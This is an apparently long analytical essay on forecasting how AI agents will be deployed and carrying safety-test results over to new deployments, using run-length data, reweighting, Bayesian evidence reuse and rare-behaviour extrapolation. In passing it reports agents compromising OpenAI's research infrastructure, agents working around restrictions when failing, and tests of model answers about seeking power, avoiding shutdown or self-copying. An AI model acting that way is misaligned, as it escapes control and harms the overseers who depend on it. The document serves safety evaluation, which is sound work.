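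Anthropic suggests two causes. Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February, and people may have switched from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks at work. Growth can lower a percentile without shortening any run. If the number of turns doubles and all the added turns are short, the new 99.9th percentile is the old 99.8th. A tester worried about harm from long runs should therefore track the number of long runs as well as the percentile.

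The later figures are hard to compare. The newsletter Latent Space read Anthropic's chart as showing a rebound when the model Opus 4.6 came out, though Anthropic described only a decline. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* used Claude Code records from companies that are mostly Jellyfish customers. In March and April, the 99.9th percentile held at around 70 to 100 minutes with Opus 4.6. It rose above 150 minutes with the next model, Opus 4.7, and then settled near 90.

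These figures come from different users, and Jellyfish counts time when the agent is idle. One agent in its sample "ran" for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build to finish. So the percentage projection's close match in April is poor evidence for the method, especially since it overshot by about a third in February.

Testers can check a projection method by withholding the most recent months of data and measuring the method's error after one, three and six months. On this evidence, they could have projected the median turn length several months ahead by assuming it would not change, but a growth curve for the longest turns was unreliable within weeks.

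### Autonomy that users hold back

Claude Code's longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. Anthropic argues that they would have jumped with each better model if ability had been the limit. It therefore thinks there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its own staff's use of Claude Code offers some support for this. Between August and December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

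An overhang makes projections less reliable because use could jump without any new model. A product team might switch on automatic approval by default, or a manager might let agents run overnight. Earlier logs would reflect the old rule, and the new runs could be many times longer.

Anthropic also supports the idea with an easily misread comparison. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted only about 42 minutes. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to do it. A model might finish a five-hour task in 20 minutes, or spend all night on something a person could do in an hour.

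Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things, but still concludes from them that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. That conclusion may be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. A model that fails half the time when its actions have no real consequences has not shown that it can handle such tasks unsupervised, and users who supervise it closely may be judging it correctly.

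Other writers have treated METR's figure as a run length. Jellyfish extrapolates METR's trend to predict that agents will be able to run for four hours on one task by the end of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a METR result and says that the later model Claude Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. Testers who applied METR's doubling time to run length would project the wrong quantity. Run length could even fall, since a faster model finishes the same task in a shorter turn.

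### From under 1% to 26% in six months

Research run by AI systems was one of the deployments anticipated at the start, and Anthropic already has part of it. In September 2026, the company published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

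Claude led under 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. A random sample of tasks drawn in February to test the next model would therefore have contained a far smaller share of AI-led tasks than the work done in August. None of the work measured had reached AL5.

This would have been hard to predict from the February logs. Even with the August figure, projections differ widely. A straight line from 1% in February 2026 through the August figure reaches 51% by February 2027. But new practices often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few people are left to convert. One way to fit such a curve is to project the log-odds of the share *p*, log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)], along a straight line, which gives about 92% by the same date. Both curves fit the two figures exactly, so more data would be needed to choose between them.

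Some of the apparent suddenness may come from the scale. By August, over 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so a large share sat just below the threshold for "leads", where a modest improvement can push many tasks over at once. Testers would get earlier warning if the company published figures for the level below the one that worries them.

The index is also a self-assessment, which Anthropic built from internal documents and Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work. METR reviewed the company's data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo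 de sus modelos*. This is compatible with the index, since a person still supervises at AL4, but it is a reason not to assume that Claude runs the laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check either account, because Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

Even so, such figures are more useful for projecting deployment than scores on capability benchmarks. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data, mostly from these benchmarks, may not reflect how far companies have automated their research. They proposed tracking this automation directly, with measures such as the share of research spending that goes on capital.

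Supervision changed as the agents took on more work. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* describes an internal Anthropic study in which the agents' combined working hours passed those of the staff in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of agent work. The hours measure computing and tool use rather than useful output, as *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) points out, but agents can also misbehave while producing nothing useful. A test that copies the supervision of early 2026 may therefore overstate how well agents are supervised at the end of the year.

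### How a release changes its own traffic

The model being tested will cause some of the change in use. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies a similar problem, in which predictions about people change the outcomes they are meant to predict. If a bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. If the bank then replaces the model, it can't rely on its old records, because they show how people behaved under the old model's interest rates.

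In the theory, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that appears after someone deploys model *θ*. Testers should therefore weight a new model's misbehaviour rates by how often each situation will occur once that model is in use. If they replay old traffic, they use the frequencies from the old model's deployment, which can make even a better model look safer than it will be. The hypothetical coding agent from earlier misbehaved in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 10% of blocked ones, and a fifth of its tasks were blocked, so its overall rate was about 2.1%. Suppose its successor misbehaves half as often in both kinds of task. Testers who replay the old traffic would forecast a rate of about 1%. But if customers trust the new agent with harder work, and half of its tasks are now blocked, the real rate is 0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 5%, or about 2.5%, which is higher than the old agent's rate even though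 the new agent is safer in both kinds of task.

Outside events also change use. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) combines a shift that the model causes with one that would have happened anyway, such as a seasonal effect or a new policy, and gives each a weight that can vary over time. Knowing these weights would help testers, because a holiday effect will pass while an effect of the model may last. Testers can't estimate them from the January logs, because the holidays ended while Claude Code was growing quickly, and both could have shortened the longest turns.

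Banks usually respond to such shifts by retraining their models as new data come in. Testers can also draw a new sample and repeat their tests after each release, but they will always be one release behind. They also have to decide how long to wait after a release before sampling. Jellyfish thinks people experiment with a new model until they learn how much to trust it, which would explain why the longest turns with Opus 4.7 rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90. If so, the first weeks of traffic do not represent the following months well.

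### From 45 minutes to 100 hours

Extrapolation is especially tempting for longer runs, because the tester already has a great many short ones. Suppose a short run has some small chance of serious misbehaviour, and call the chance per hour, for a run that has gone well so far, the hazard. If the hazard is a constant *h*, then

probability of misbehaviour within *t* hours = 1 − e^(−*h* × *t*)

As an illustration, if a fault had a 0.1% chance of spoiling a run in each hour, it would spoil about 0.075% of 45-minute runs. Hardly anyone would notice it in today's use, but it would spoil about 9.5% of 100-hour runs.

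This calculation needs a good estimate of the hazard, and it takes many short runs to get one. A thousand 45-minute runs total 750 hours, and at a hazard of 0.1% per hour there is a 47% chance that none of them fails. A tester who saw no failures could rule out, with 95% confidence, only hazards above about 0.4% per hour. At 0.4% per hour, a 100-hour run fails about a third of the time.

It also assumes that the hazard is no higher in the hundredth hour than in the first. The table compares this with two other invented cases. In one, a tenth of runs have a hazard of 1% per hour, perhaps because of badly written instructions, and the other runs have no hazard. In the other, the hazard starts at 0.1% per hour and doubles every 24 hours.

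| Hazard | 45-minute run | 100-hour run |
|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.1% per hour | 0.075% | 9.5% |
| 1% per hour in a tenth of runs, zero in the rest | 0.075% | 6.3% |
| Starts at 0.1% per hour and doubles daily | 0.076% | 44% |

No realistic number of 45-minute runs would distinguish these cases, yet the risk in a long run varies by a factor of seven.

The hazard may rise or fall over time. The average hazard falls if badly instructed runs go wrong early and drop out. It also falls if the agent spends much of its time waiting, as some agents in Jellyfish's sample did, because an idle agent does nothing wrong. Measuring the hazard per action instead of per hour would remove the distortion from waiting.

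A long run gives an agent time to build on its own mistakes, lose track of instructions from days before and collect passwords and files that it didn't have at the start. Long runs may also involve harder work, and Anthropic finds that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. An agent that is failing has more occasion to cheat or work around a restriction, though failure itself isn't misbehaviour. Some events also happen at a fixed time, such as a login expiring after 24 hours, so the risk of misbehaviour may jump at a point that no short run reaches.

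Testers can look for such changes by comparing the early and late hours of the longest runs they have, but they will have few long runs. Out of a million Claude Code turns in early January 2026, only about 1,000 lasted longer than 45 minutes, and a 100-hour run is more than 130 times that length.

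## What can statistics carry over from an old deployment to a new one?

A developer preparing a new deployment usually has plenty of results from an old one. Many of the same situations will come up again at different rates, so the old results should still be useful. Statisticians have methods for adjusting old data to fit new conditions, but the contents of the old data limit what these methods can do.

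### Reweighting old results

The standard correction is importance weighting, which counts each old result more or less heavily according to how much commoner its situation will be. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, define the weight as a ratio:

weight of a situation = its probability in the new deployment ÷ its probability in the old data

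The tester multiplies each result by its weight and takes the average. The hypothetical coding agent from earlier misbehaved in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 10% of blocked ones. Blocked tasks made up 1% of the test but 20% of the deployment, so each blocked result gets a weight of 0.20 ÷ 0.01, or 20, and each ordinary result gets 0.80 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.81. The weighted average is about 2.1%, which is the true rate in the deployment.

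Weighting makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 1,000 tasks, only ten are blocked, and each one in which the agent misbehaves raises the estimate by two percentage points. There is a 35% chance that the agent behaves well in all ten, and the tester would then estimate about 0.08% instead of 2.1%. A common rule of thumb for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is about 215, so the 1,000 weighted results give roughly the same precision as 215 results drawn from the deployment itself. *Mandoline* (2021), a paper on evaluating models under distribution shift, describes a more extreme case, in which the old and new data barely overlap. The few old examples that resemble the new ones can then receive very high weights, while the rest hardly affect the estimate.

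Weighting also relies on the model behaving the same way in each kind of situation before and after the change. Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, show how this can fail with a simulated example of estimating a tumour's size from a scan. The image depends on both the size of the tumour and the dose of contrast agent. If patients with a low dose seldom enter the dataset, a given image implies a different tumour size in the dataset than in the hospital. Reweighting agent logs can fail in the same way if they record the type of task but not whether anyone was watching. If people watched most of the old runs but will watch few of the new ones, reweighting by type of task would give the misbehaviour rate of a mostly watched agent, even if the new task shares were accurate.

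### Situations missing from the old data

If a situation has zero probability in the old data, its weight is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. Dockès and colleagues give the example of predicting heart failure from a dataset that contains only men. If the dataset included a few women, the researchers could give them more weight, but they can't do this when it includes none.

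A tester can easily miss this problem because the calculation uses weights only for situations in the old data, so it still produces a number. Fang and colleagues prove that this number is always too low in the setting they study, where every case carries some positive loss. A misbehaviour rate can be zero in the missing situations, but the reweighted estimate still can't be too high, because it leaves them out. Fang and colleagues also point out that existing statistical tests for a shift can't distinguish a change in the support from a change in the frequencies alone, so the tester has to find this out from another source, such as the list of permissions the agent is about to receive.

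*DOLCE* (2025), a paper on evaluating a new decision rule using records made under an old one, describes two options for this case. The analyst can switch to a question that can be answered from the records, or calculate upper and lower bounds on the answer to the original question.

*Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* illustrates a restriction of the first kind. The researchers wanted to extend the results of a trial in Senegal to other parts of the country. Of the 433 communes, they left out 247 where seasonal preventive malaria treatment was not standard care, and another 57 that were more densely populated than the trial site. Their estimates cover the remaining 129 and assume that malaria services there are comparable to those in the trial. An AI developer could similarly limit its safety claim about an agent to the kinds of work in its logs. That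 claim helps with the release decision only if the developer also prevents the agent from doing other kinds of work.

### Putting limits on the unknown part

The second option keeps the original question. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 familiar situations, and 2% of future use will be of a new kind. If *r* is the unknown number of failures per 100,000 situations of the new kind, then

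overall rate per 100,000 = 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × *r*

With no evidence about the new kind, *r* could be anything from 0 to 100,000, so the overall rate lies between about 10 and 2,010 per 100,000. Another billion familiar conversations would make the 10 more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) divides the problem in the same way, into a part that the old data cover and a part that they don't. It tightens the limits on the second part by assuming smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes. That assumption might be reasonable for an agent whose maximum payment will soon rise from $100 to $120. It is hard to defend for an agent that has never made a payment, because the old data include no payments to compare with the new ones.

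Direct tests of the new kind of use narrow the range much faster. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3 ÷ *n*, known as the rule of three. After 300 failure-free runs, the tester can rule out rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce 300 clean runs less than 5% of the time. The new kind of use then adds at most 0.02 × 1,000, or 20 per 100,000, and the limit on the overall rate falls from 2,010 to about 30.

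So 300 runs can set a limit that a billion old conversations can't, but only if the runs represent the new kind of situation. The table shows what happens to the limit when something about the runs is wrong.

| Evidence about the new kind of use | Upper limit on the overall rate, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 2,010 |
| 300 clean runs that represent all of it | 30 |
| 300 clean runs that represent only half of it | 1,020 |
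| 300 clean runs, but the model misbehaves ten times as often in real use | 210 |
| 300 clean runs, but the new kind makes up 10% of use instead of 2% | 109 |

The third row is the most worrying. A tester might try a payment agent on 300 invoices from regular suppliers, although half of its real payments will be refunds or go to new suppliers. The 1% limit doesn't apply to those payments, so most of the original uncertainty returns. Testing the agent on 3,000 invoices from regular suppliers instead of 300 would lower the limit only from 1,020 to 1,011.

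### Driverless cars in new conditions

Engineers who assess driverless cars have done the closest work on this problem, because companies test a car in one city or season and then want to drive it in another. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) borrows the "operational profile" from software testing. This is the probability distribution of the inputs a system will receive in operation, and it corresponds to the target distribution for an AI model. The paper measures a car's safety by the probability that it fails in a scenario drawn at random from this profile.

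Haensel, Adriano and colleagues (2020), in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing*, use such a profile to allocate tests. They sort driving inputs into classes and estimate each class's share of use. After *t* failure-free tests in a class, they put its probability of failure at 1 ÷ (2 + *t*), so an untested class has a probability of one half. When cars enter a new city, the company updates the shares with data from the whole fleet and runs more tests if the estimated risk then exceeds a limit.

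If all failures are equally serious, the best number of tests for a class under this formula is roughly proportional to the square root of its share. A new kind of situation that makes up 2% of use should then get about an eighth of the tests. But the fleet can supply the new shares only once the cars are driving in the new city.

Other researchers have used conservative Bayesian inference to study how much confidence a failure-free record in the old conditions justifies before much evidence has arrived from the new ones. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as evidence comes in. With few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and an assessor rarely has good grounds for a complete one. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a few beliefs they can defend, considers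 every prior that fits those beliefs, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors would give.

For example, an assessor is 80% confident that a car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios, and wants to claim that it fails in at most 1 in 1,000. The least favourable prior puts 80% of the probability on exactly 1 in 10,000 and the other 20% just above 1 in 1,000. After 200 failure-free scenarios, the confidence in the claim is

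(0.8 × 0.9999^200) ÷ (0.8 × 0.9999^200 + 0.2 × 0.999^200) = 82.7%

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the method to a car that has driven through autumn and winter and will now drive through spring and summer in the same city. The assessor holds the 80% belief for each season and is 90% confident that the probability of failure is no higher in summer than in winter. The 90% is plausible in this example because adverse scenarios fall from 14% of driving in winter to 9% in summer.

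With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report 84.4% confidence without winter evidence and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones. Each additional winter scenario adds less confidence, because no amount of winter evidence can rule out that summer is worse.

These figures are an illustration, not a rate that testers could apply elsewhere. The paper leaves out the proof, and both confidence figures look too high. The calculation above gives 82.7% for the case without winter evidence. With 1,000 winter scenarios, at least one prior that satisfies all the stated beliefs gives 84.7%, so the worst case can't be as high as 89.9%.

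### How doubt about "no worse" erodes the evidence

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows how sensitive the method is to the "no worse" belief. In its example, a car has driven about 69 million miles in City A without a fatality. Before those miles, the assessor was 90% confident that the car was 100 times safer than human drivers. Together, the miles and this belief justify 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as a human driver in City A. The company now wants to make the same claim for City B.

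| Confidence that City B is no worse | Fatality-free miles still needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |
| 50% | About 300 million |
| 10% or less | No amount is enough |

The 50% figure comes from putting that value into their formula. A conventional test like the rule of three, which uses no prior beliefs, needs 275 million miles. The two methods define confidence differently, so the comparison is loose, but an assessor with evenly balanced doubt gains little by using the evidence from City A. The last row, where no amount of safe driving in City B is enough, is counterintuitive. It arises because the assessor in this example has no separate belief about City B, and the worst prior is then one under which the claim is false whatever the car does.

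If the assessor has any doubt that City B is as safe as City A, a very long clean record in City A can eventually increase the number of miles needed in City B, after first reducing it. This happens because a near-perfect record makes it more plausible that City A is unusually easy and City B is not.

### What an agent's record is worth after a change of permissions

Wider permissions usually make it implausible that an agent's new deployment is no worse than its old one, whereas this was plausible for the car because summer has less bad weather. The payment agent can still write a bad draft, and now it can also send the money. An assessor might be only 10% confident, or less, that the new deployment is no worse. The old record would then add little or nothing, and the assessor would have to rely on direct tests of the new deployment.

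There are exceptions. The coding agent misbehaved mostly in blocked tasks, and granting it the missing permissions would unblock many of them, so it could misbehave less often. But each failure might do more harm, and the assessor would need to decide whether "no worse" refers to the number of failures or to the harm they do.

The assumption is easier to defend when a deployment becomes more restricted. A company might let its own staff use an agent with broad permissions, then offer customers a version that can only read files and must stop after an hour. But customers may use it for different work, and the company may have updated the model. The seasonal study keeps the car fixed and leaves changes to the system for future work. The two-city study applies the same mathematics to a new version of the car, but the assessor still has to justify believing that the new version is no worse.

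An assessor can also divide a wider deployment into steps. Reading an invoice and drafting the payment may hardly change when the agent gains permission to pay, so the assessor could reasonably reuse evidence from the old deployment for those steps and focus the new tests on the payment itself. This would work only if the steps are separate, because an agent might read an invoice less carefully when nobody will check the draft.

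The calculations for borrowing evidence also treat scenarios or miles as independent. This is only roughly true of driving, and much less true of an agent's work. A mistake in step 10 of a run can affect everything after it, so a thousand steps in one run can't be counted as a thousand independent scenarios. Counting whole runs instead is safer, but it leaves the assessor with far less evidence.

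The old records may also lack important detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides whether a car should intervene to avoid danger. A log might record that the software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger. The paper finds that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to use them conservatively. An agent's log that marks each run only as "misbehaved" or "did not misbehave" could lead to the same problem.

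Interventions leave another gap in the evidence. If a car brakes and doesn't crash, the log doesn't show whether it needed to brake. Likewise, if a person corrects an agent's draft payment and no loss follows, the company can't tell whether the agent would have been safe without the correction. To judge the agent, an assessor would have to examine the drafts and work out what would have happened if nobody had checked them.

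### Measuring representativeness when the target is uncertain

Before borrowing results from an existing set of tests, a developer might want a number for how closely the tests match the planned deployment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, propose such a measure for driverless cars. They distinguish between a car's operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers intend it to drive safely, and its target operational domain, the conditions it will actually meet. They sort scenarios from both the tests and the target domain into the same categories and compare the shares. One of their two measures is the total variation distance:

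distance = ½ × sum over all categories of |share in the tests − share in the target domain|

A distance of 0 means that the shares are identical, and 1 means that the tests and the target domain have no category in common. If each category has the same misbehaviour rate in the tests as in the target domain, the distance also limits the error in an unweighted test. For example, if the distance is 0.2 and the categories' misbehaviour rates are between 0% and 10%, the test's overall rate can be wrong by at most two percentage points.

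The shares in the target domain are uncertain, so they estimate them by combining a prior guess with whatever data they have:

estimated share = (*s* × guessed share + number observed in the category) ÷ (*s* + total number observed)

Here *s* is the number of observations the guess is treated as being worth. Nobody knows the right value, so they use a range and report an interval for the distance. In their example, which has 32 combinations of weather, road, time of day, traffic and speed, *s* runs from 5 to 20 and the distance from 0.0011 to 0.0045. They deliberately weighted the tests towards difficult conditions, such as bad weather and night driving, but describe the tests as still broadly in line with the target domain. The data are synthetic, so the small distance illustrates the calculation but is little evidence of how well real tests would do.

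For a deployment that doesn't exist yet, this interval can be badly misleading. With no observations, the estimated share equals the guessed share whatever the value of *s*. The interval then shrinks to a single point, so the result looks most precise when there are no data. The method also allows a range of guesses, which a tester with no usage data would need to use.

For example, suppose a developer's tests consist of 80% ordinary tasks, 15% blocked tasks and 5% payments. One colleague expects 70%, 20% and 10% in the deployment, and another expects 50%, 20% and 30%. The distance between the tests and the deployment is 0.1 on the first guess and 0.3 on the second, so the developer should report the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. The first 100 real tasks then include 60 ordinary tasks, 20 blocked tasks and 20 payments. If each guess counts for as much as 20 observations, the interval narrows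 to between 0.18 and 0.22. The colleagues now largely agree that the tests are a moderately poor match for the deployment.

When nobody has a credible guess, the researchers suggest giving every category the same share. But the result depends on how finely the tester divides situations into categories. If a tester splits payments into refunds, invoices and salaries, payments as a whole receive a larger share, even though the deployment hasn't changed.

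The measure also leaves out conditions outside the design domain, even if the car will meet them. That may be reasonable for a car that can refuse to drive in fog. But people regularly use AI models for things their developers didn't intend, and a tester who left out those uses would miss some of the situations most likely to cause trouble.

### Rare behaviour across many more requests

A new deployment may also be much larger than the tests that preceded it, so failures too rare to appear in the tests may appear in use, even if the requests are of the same kind. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to predict such failures before any occur.

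For each test request, they estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which they call its elicitation probability. A request that looks harmless after one try may have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Most of the danger in a large deployment often comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, so they study how the highest value grows with the number of requests. They convert each probability *p* to a score:

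score = −log(−log *p*)

Extreme value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the highest score rises by about the same amount each time the number of requests grows tenfold. One method fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger numbers of requests.

For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. On the straight line, −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of requests grows tenfold, in this case by a third. The forecast is about 1 in 460 for the riskiest of 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Ordinary testing with one reply per request would probably have found no failures among the first 1,000.

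Jones and colleagues tested this method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The line behind each forecast depends on only ten requests, so an unlucky set of tests can make the forecast inaccurate.

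The researchers also used the method to forecast a model's tendency to give misaligned answers. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant. Under each set, the model answered multiple-choice questions about whether to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not match its behaviour in open-ended work.

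In all these experiments, the test requests and the later ones came from the same source, and the paper does not "study distribution shifts between evaluation and deployment queries." The results therefore support extrapolating from a thousand requests to a hundred thousand of the same kind, but give no evidence about new kinds. An agent with no payment tool has a payment probability of exactly zero on every request, so its score is undefined and there is no line to extend. Even a line that fit the old requests well would give wrong forecasts if 2% of future requests were of a new kind that made the model misbehave half the time.

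The method could be more useful once testers have situations that represent the new kind. If 300 runs produce no failures, the rule of three uses only that fact. Elicitation probabilities would also show how close each situation came to producing a failure, and whether a few were much more dangerous than the rest. But when Jones and colleagues estimated these probabilities by repeated sampling, they needed at least 100 replies to each request. At that rate, 300 situations would require 30,000 runs. This is feasible for short replies, but an agent that works for a day at a time would need 30,000 days. Testers could reduce this time by saving a long run just before an important decision and repeating only that decision.

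## How can forecasts tell testers which future deployments to sample?

Three hundred clean runs can put a limit on the estimated risk from a new kind of use only if testers know what that use will look like and roughly how much of it there will be. Old records don't contain this information, so testers have to forecast it. One way is scenario forecasting, in which forecasters describe several possible futures in enough detail to plan for each. Testers need forecasts of what people will let models do, but most published forecasts about AI concern what models will be able to do.

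### From a forecast to a test plan

Suppose a company plans to release an AI research agent next year. Its testers first list the uncertain features of the deployment that could change how the agent behaves. The four that usually matter are how long the agent works without human input, what it has permission to do, how many other agents it works with, and how closely people watch it.

Three levels for each feature would give the testers 81 combinations, many of which nobody would deploy, such as a team of twenty agents with a person approving every action. Brunswik objected to this kind of factorial design. A good forecast avoids the problem because it describes which features will occur together.

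The testers then write a deployment specification for each plausible combination, which is a description detailed enough for someone else to build tests from. Three invented ones might look like this:

| | Supervised task | Day-long run | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run length | Under an hour | Up to 24 hours | Several days |
| Permissions | Edits a private copy of the code | Also starts experiments within a budget | Also changes the code that everyone uses |
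| Other agents | None | A few helpers that it starts itself | About twenty |
| Oversight | A person reads every result | A person checks once a day | Another AI reviews the work, and a person reads a weekly summary |
| Expected share of runs | 70–95% | 4–25% | 0–5% |

Testers treat each specification as a stratum, a class of situations that they sample and score separately. They weight each stratum's misbehaviour rate by its expected share, so if day-long runs have a 4% share, testers can give them more than 4% of the tests without distorting the overall rate.

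After release, testers compare the forecast with what customers do and revise the plan. They can fix wrong shares by reweighting, but a deployment they left out needs new tests, and customers may already be using the agent that way while those tests are run. It therefore makes sense to put more effort into the list of specifications than into the exact weights, and to include some deployments that seem unlikely.

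### Where the specifications come from

Developers' plans are one source of forecasts. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) restates the company's aim of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This gives testers a date and a kind of work, and OpenAI also wants the system to work under human supervision. But the paper doesn't specify how long the system would run or what permissions it would have, and "supervision" could mean reading every result or skimming a summary once a week.

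AI companies' plans for their own systems deserve some weight, because each company also decides what its agents may do. In autumn 2025, The Information reported that OpenAI expected to have an AI system at the level of a research intern by September 2026. OpenAI says it met that target, though by its own measurements and its own definition of an intern. Other companies' predictions look less reliable. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, gives Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance. The post also criticises the lack of intermediate predictions from Anthropic, and tries to work out what would have to happen along the way. Testers can break a company's plan into intermediate steps in the same way. Before a company lets agents run a research programme for a month, it will presumably let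 them run single experiments overnight, so testers need to write a specification for overnight experiments first.

Plans can also change for reasons that have little to do with ability. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down the service it used for training and brought it back with tighter restrictions. In August, it confined its Astra model to higher-security environments because of evidence about the model's hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, and increases for other models offset about 85% of the drop. A forecaster in June would probably have assumed that permissions would only widen. Testers should write at least one specification in which permissions narrow and an older model does the work.

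Product roadmaps show what a company plans to offer, but customers may not want it. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that OpenAI piloted a ChatGPT checkout feature with Walmart and got underwhelming results, and that OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to attract users to their browsers with built-in agents. Walmart then had more success with a chatbot inside its own app, which about half of the app's users have tried. Testers who weighted their samples according to the launch announcements would have tested too many ChatGPT purchases and too few conversations inside a shop's app.

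The heaviest current users may be a better guide, because their work leaves records. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using over $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using over $7,000. The research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each day of human work, and a growing number of people ran four or more agents at once. If ordinary customers will work like this in a year or two, testers could base a specification on these researchers' logs today.

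That condition is doubtful, since few customers would pay $7,000 a day. But the logs are also a reminder to include people when imagining future deployments. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little high-level planning. People also still direct the research at Anthropic, though The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that METR saw signs there that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. For tests of next year's research agents, a specification with occasional human correction is therefore at least as important as one without any.

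Scenario narratives try to combine these pieces. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional company that automates its own research and reaches superintelligence in 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote it, said they hoped it would "rhyme with reality". Some of its details are the kind a tester needs, such as personal assistants that check in with the user before a purchase, coding agents that take instructions through Slack and Teams, and research agents that search the internet for half an hour before answering.

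A panel of experts can show how much forecasters disagree, which a single story can't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys repeatedly about the future of AI. Roughly half of the total variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty, and the other half came from disagreement between experts. Testers who consult only one expert will therefore tend to get a range that is too narrow, even if that expert is open about being unsure.

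### How such forecasts have fared

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) concluded that progress on the AI 2027 story's numerical measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and the graders thought that gave it too much influence.

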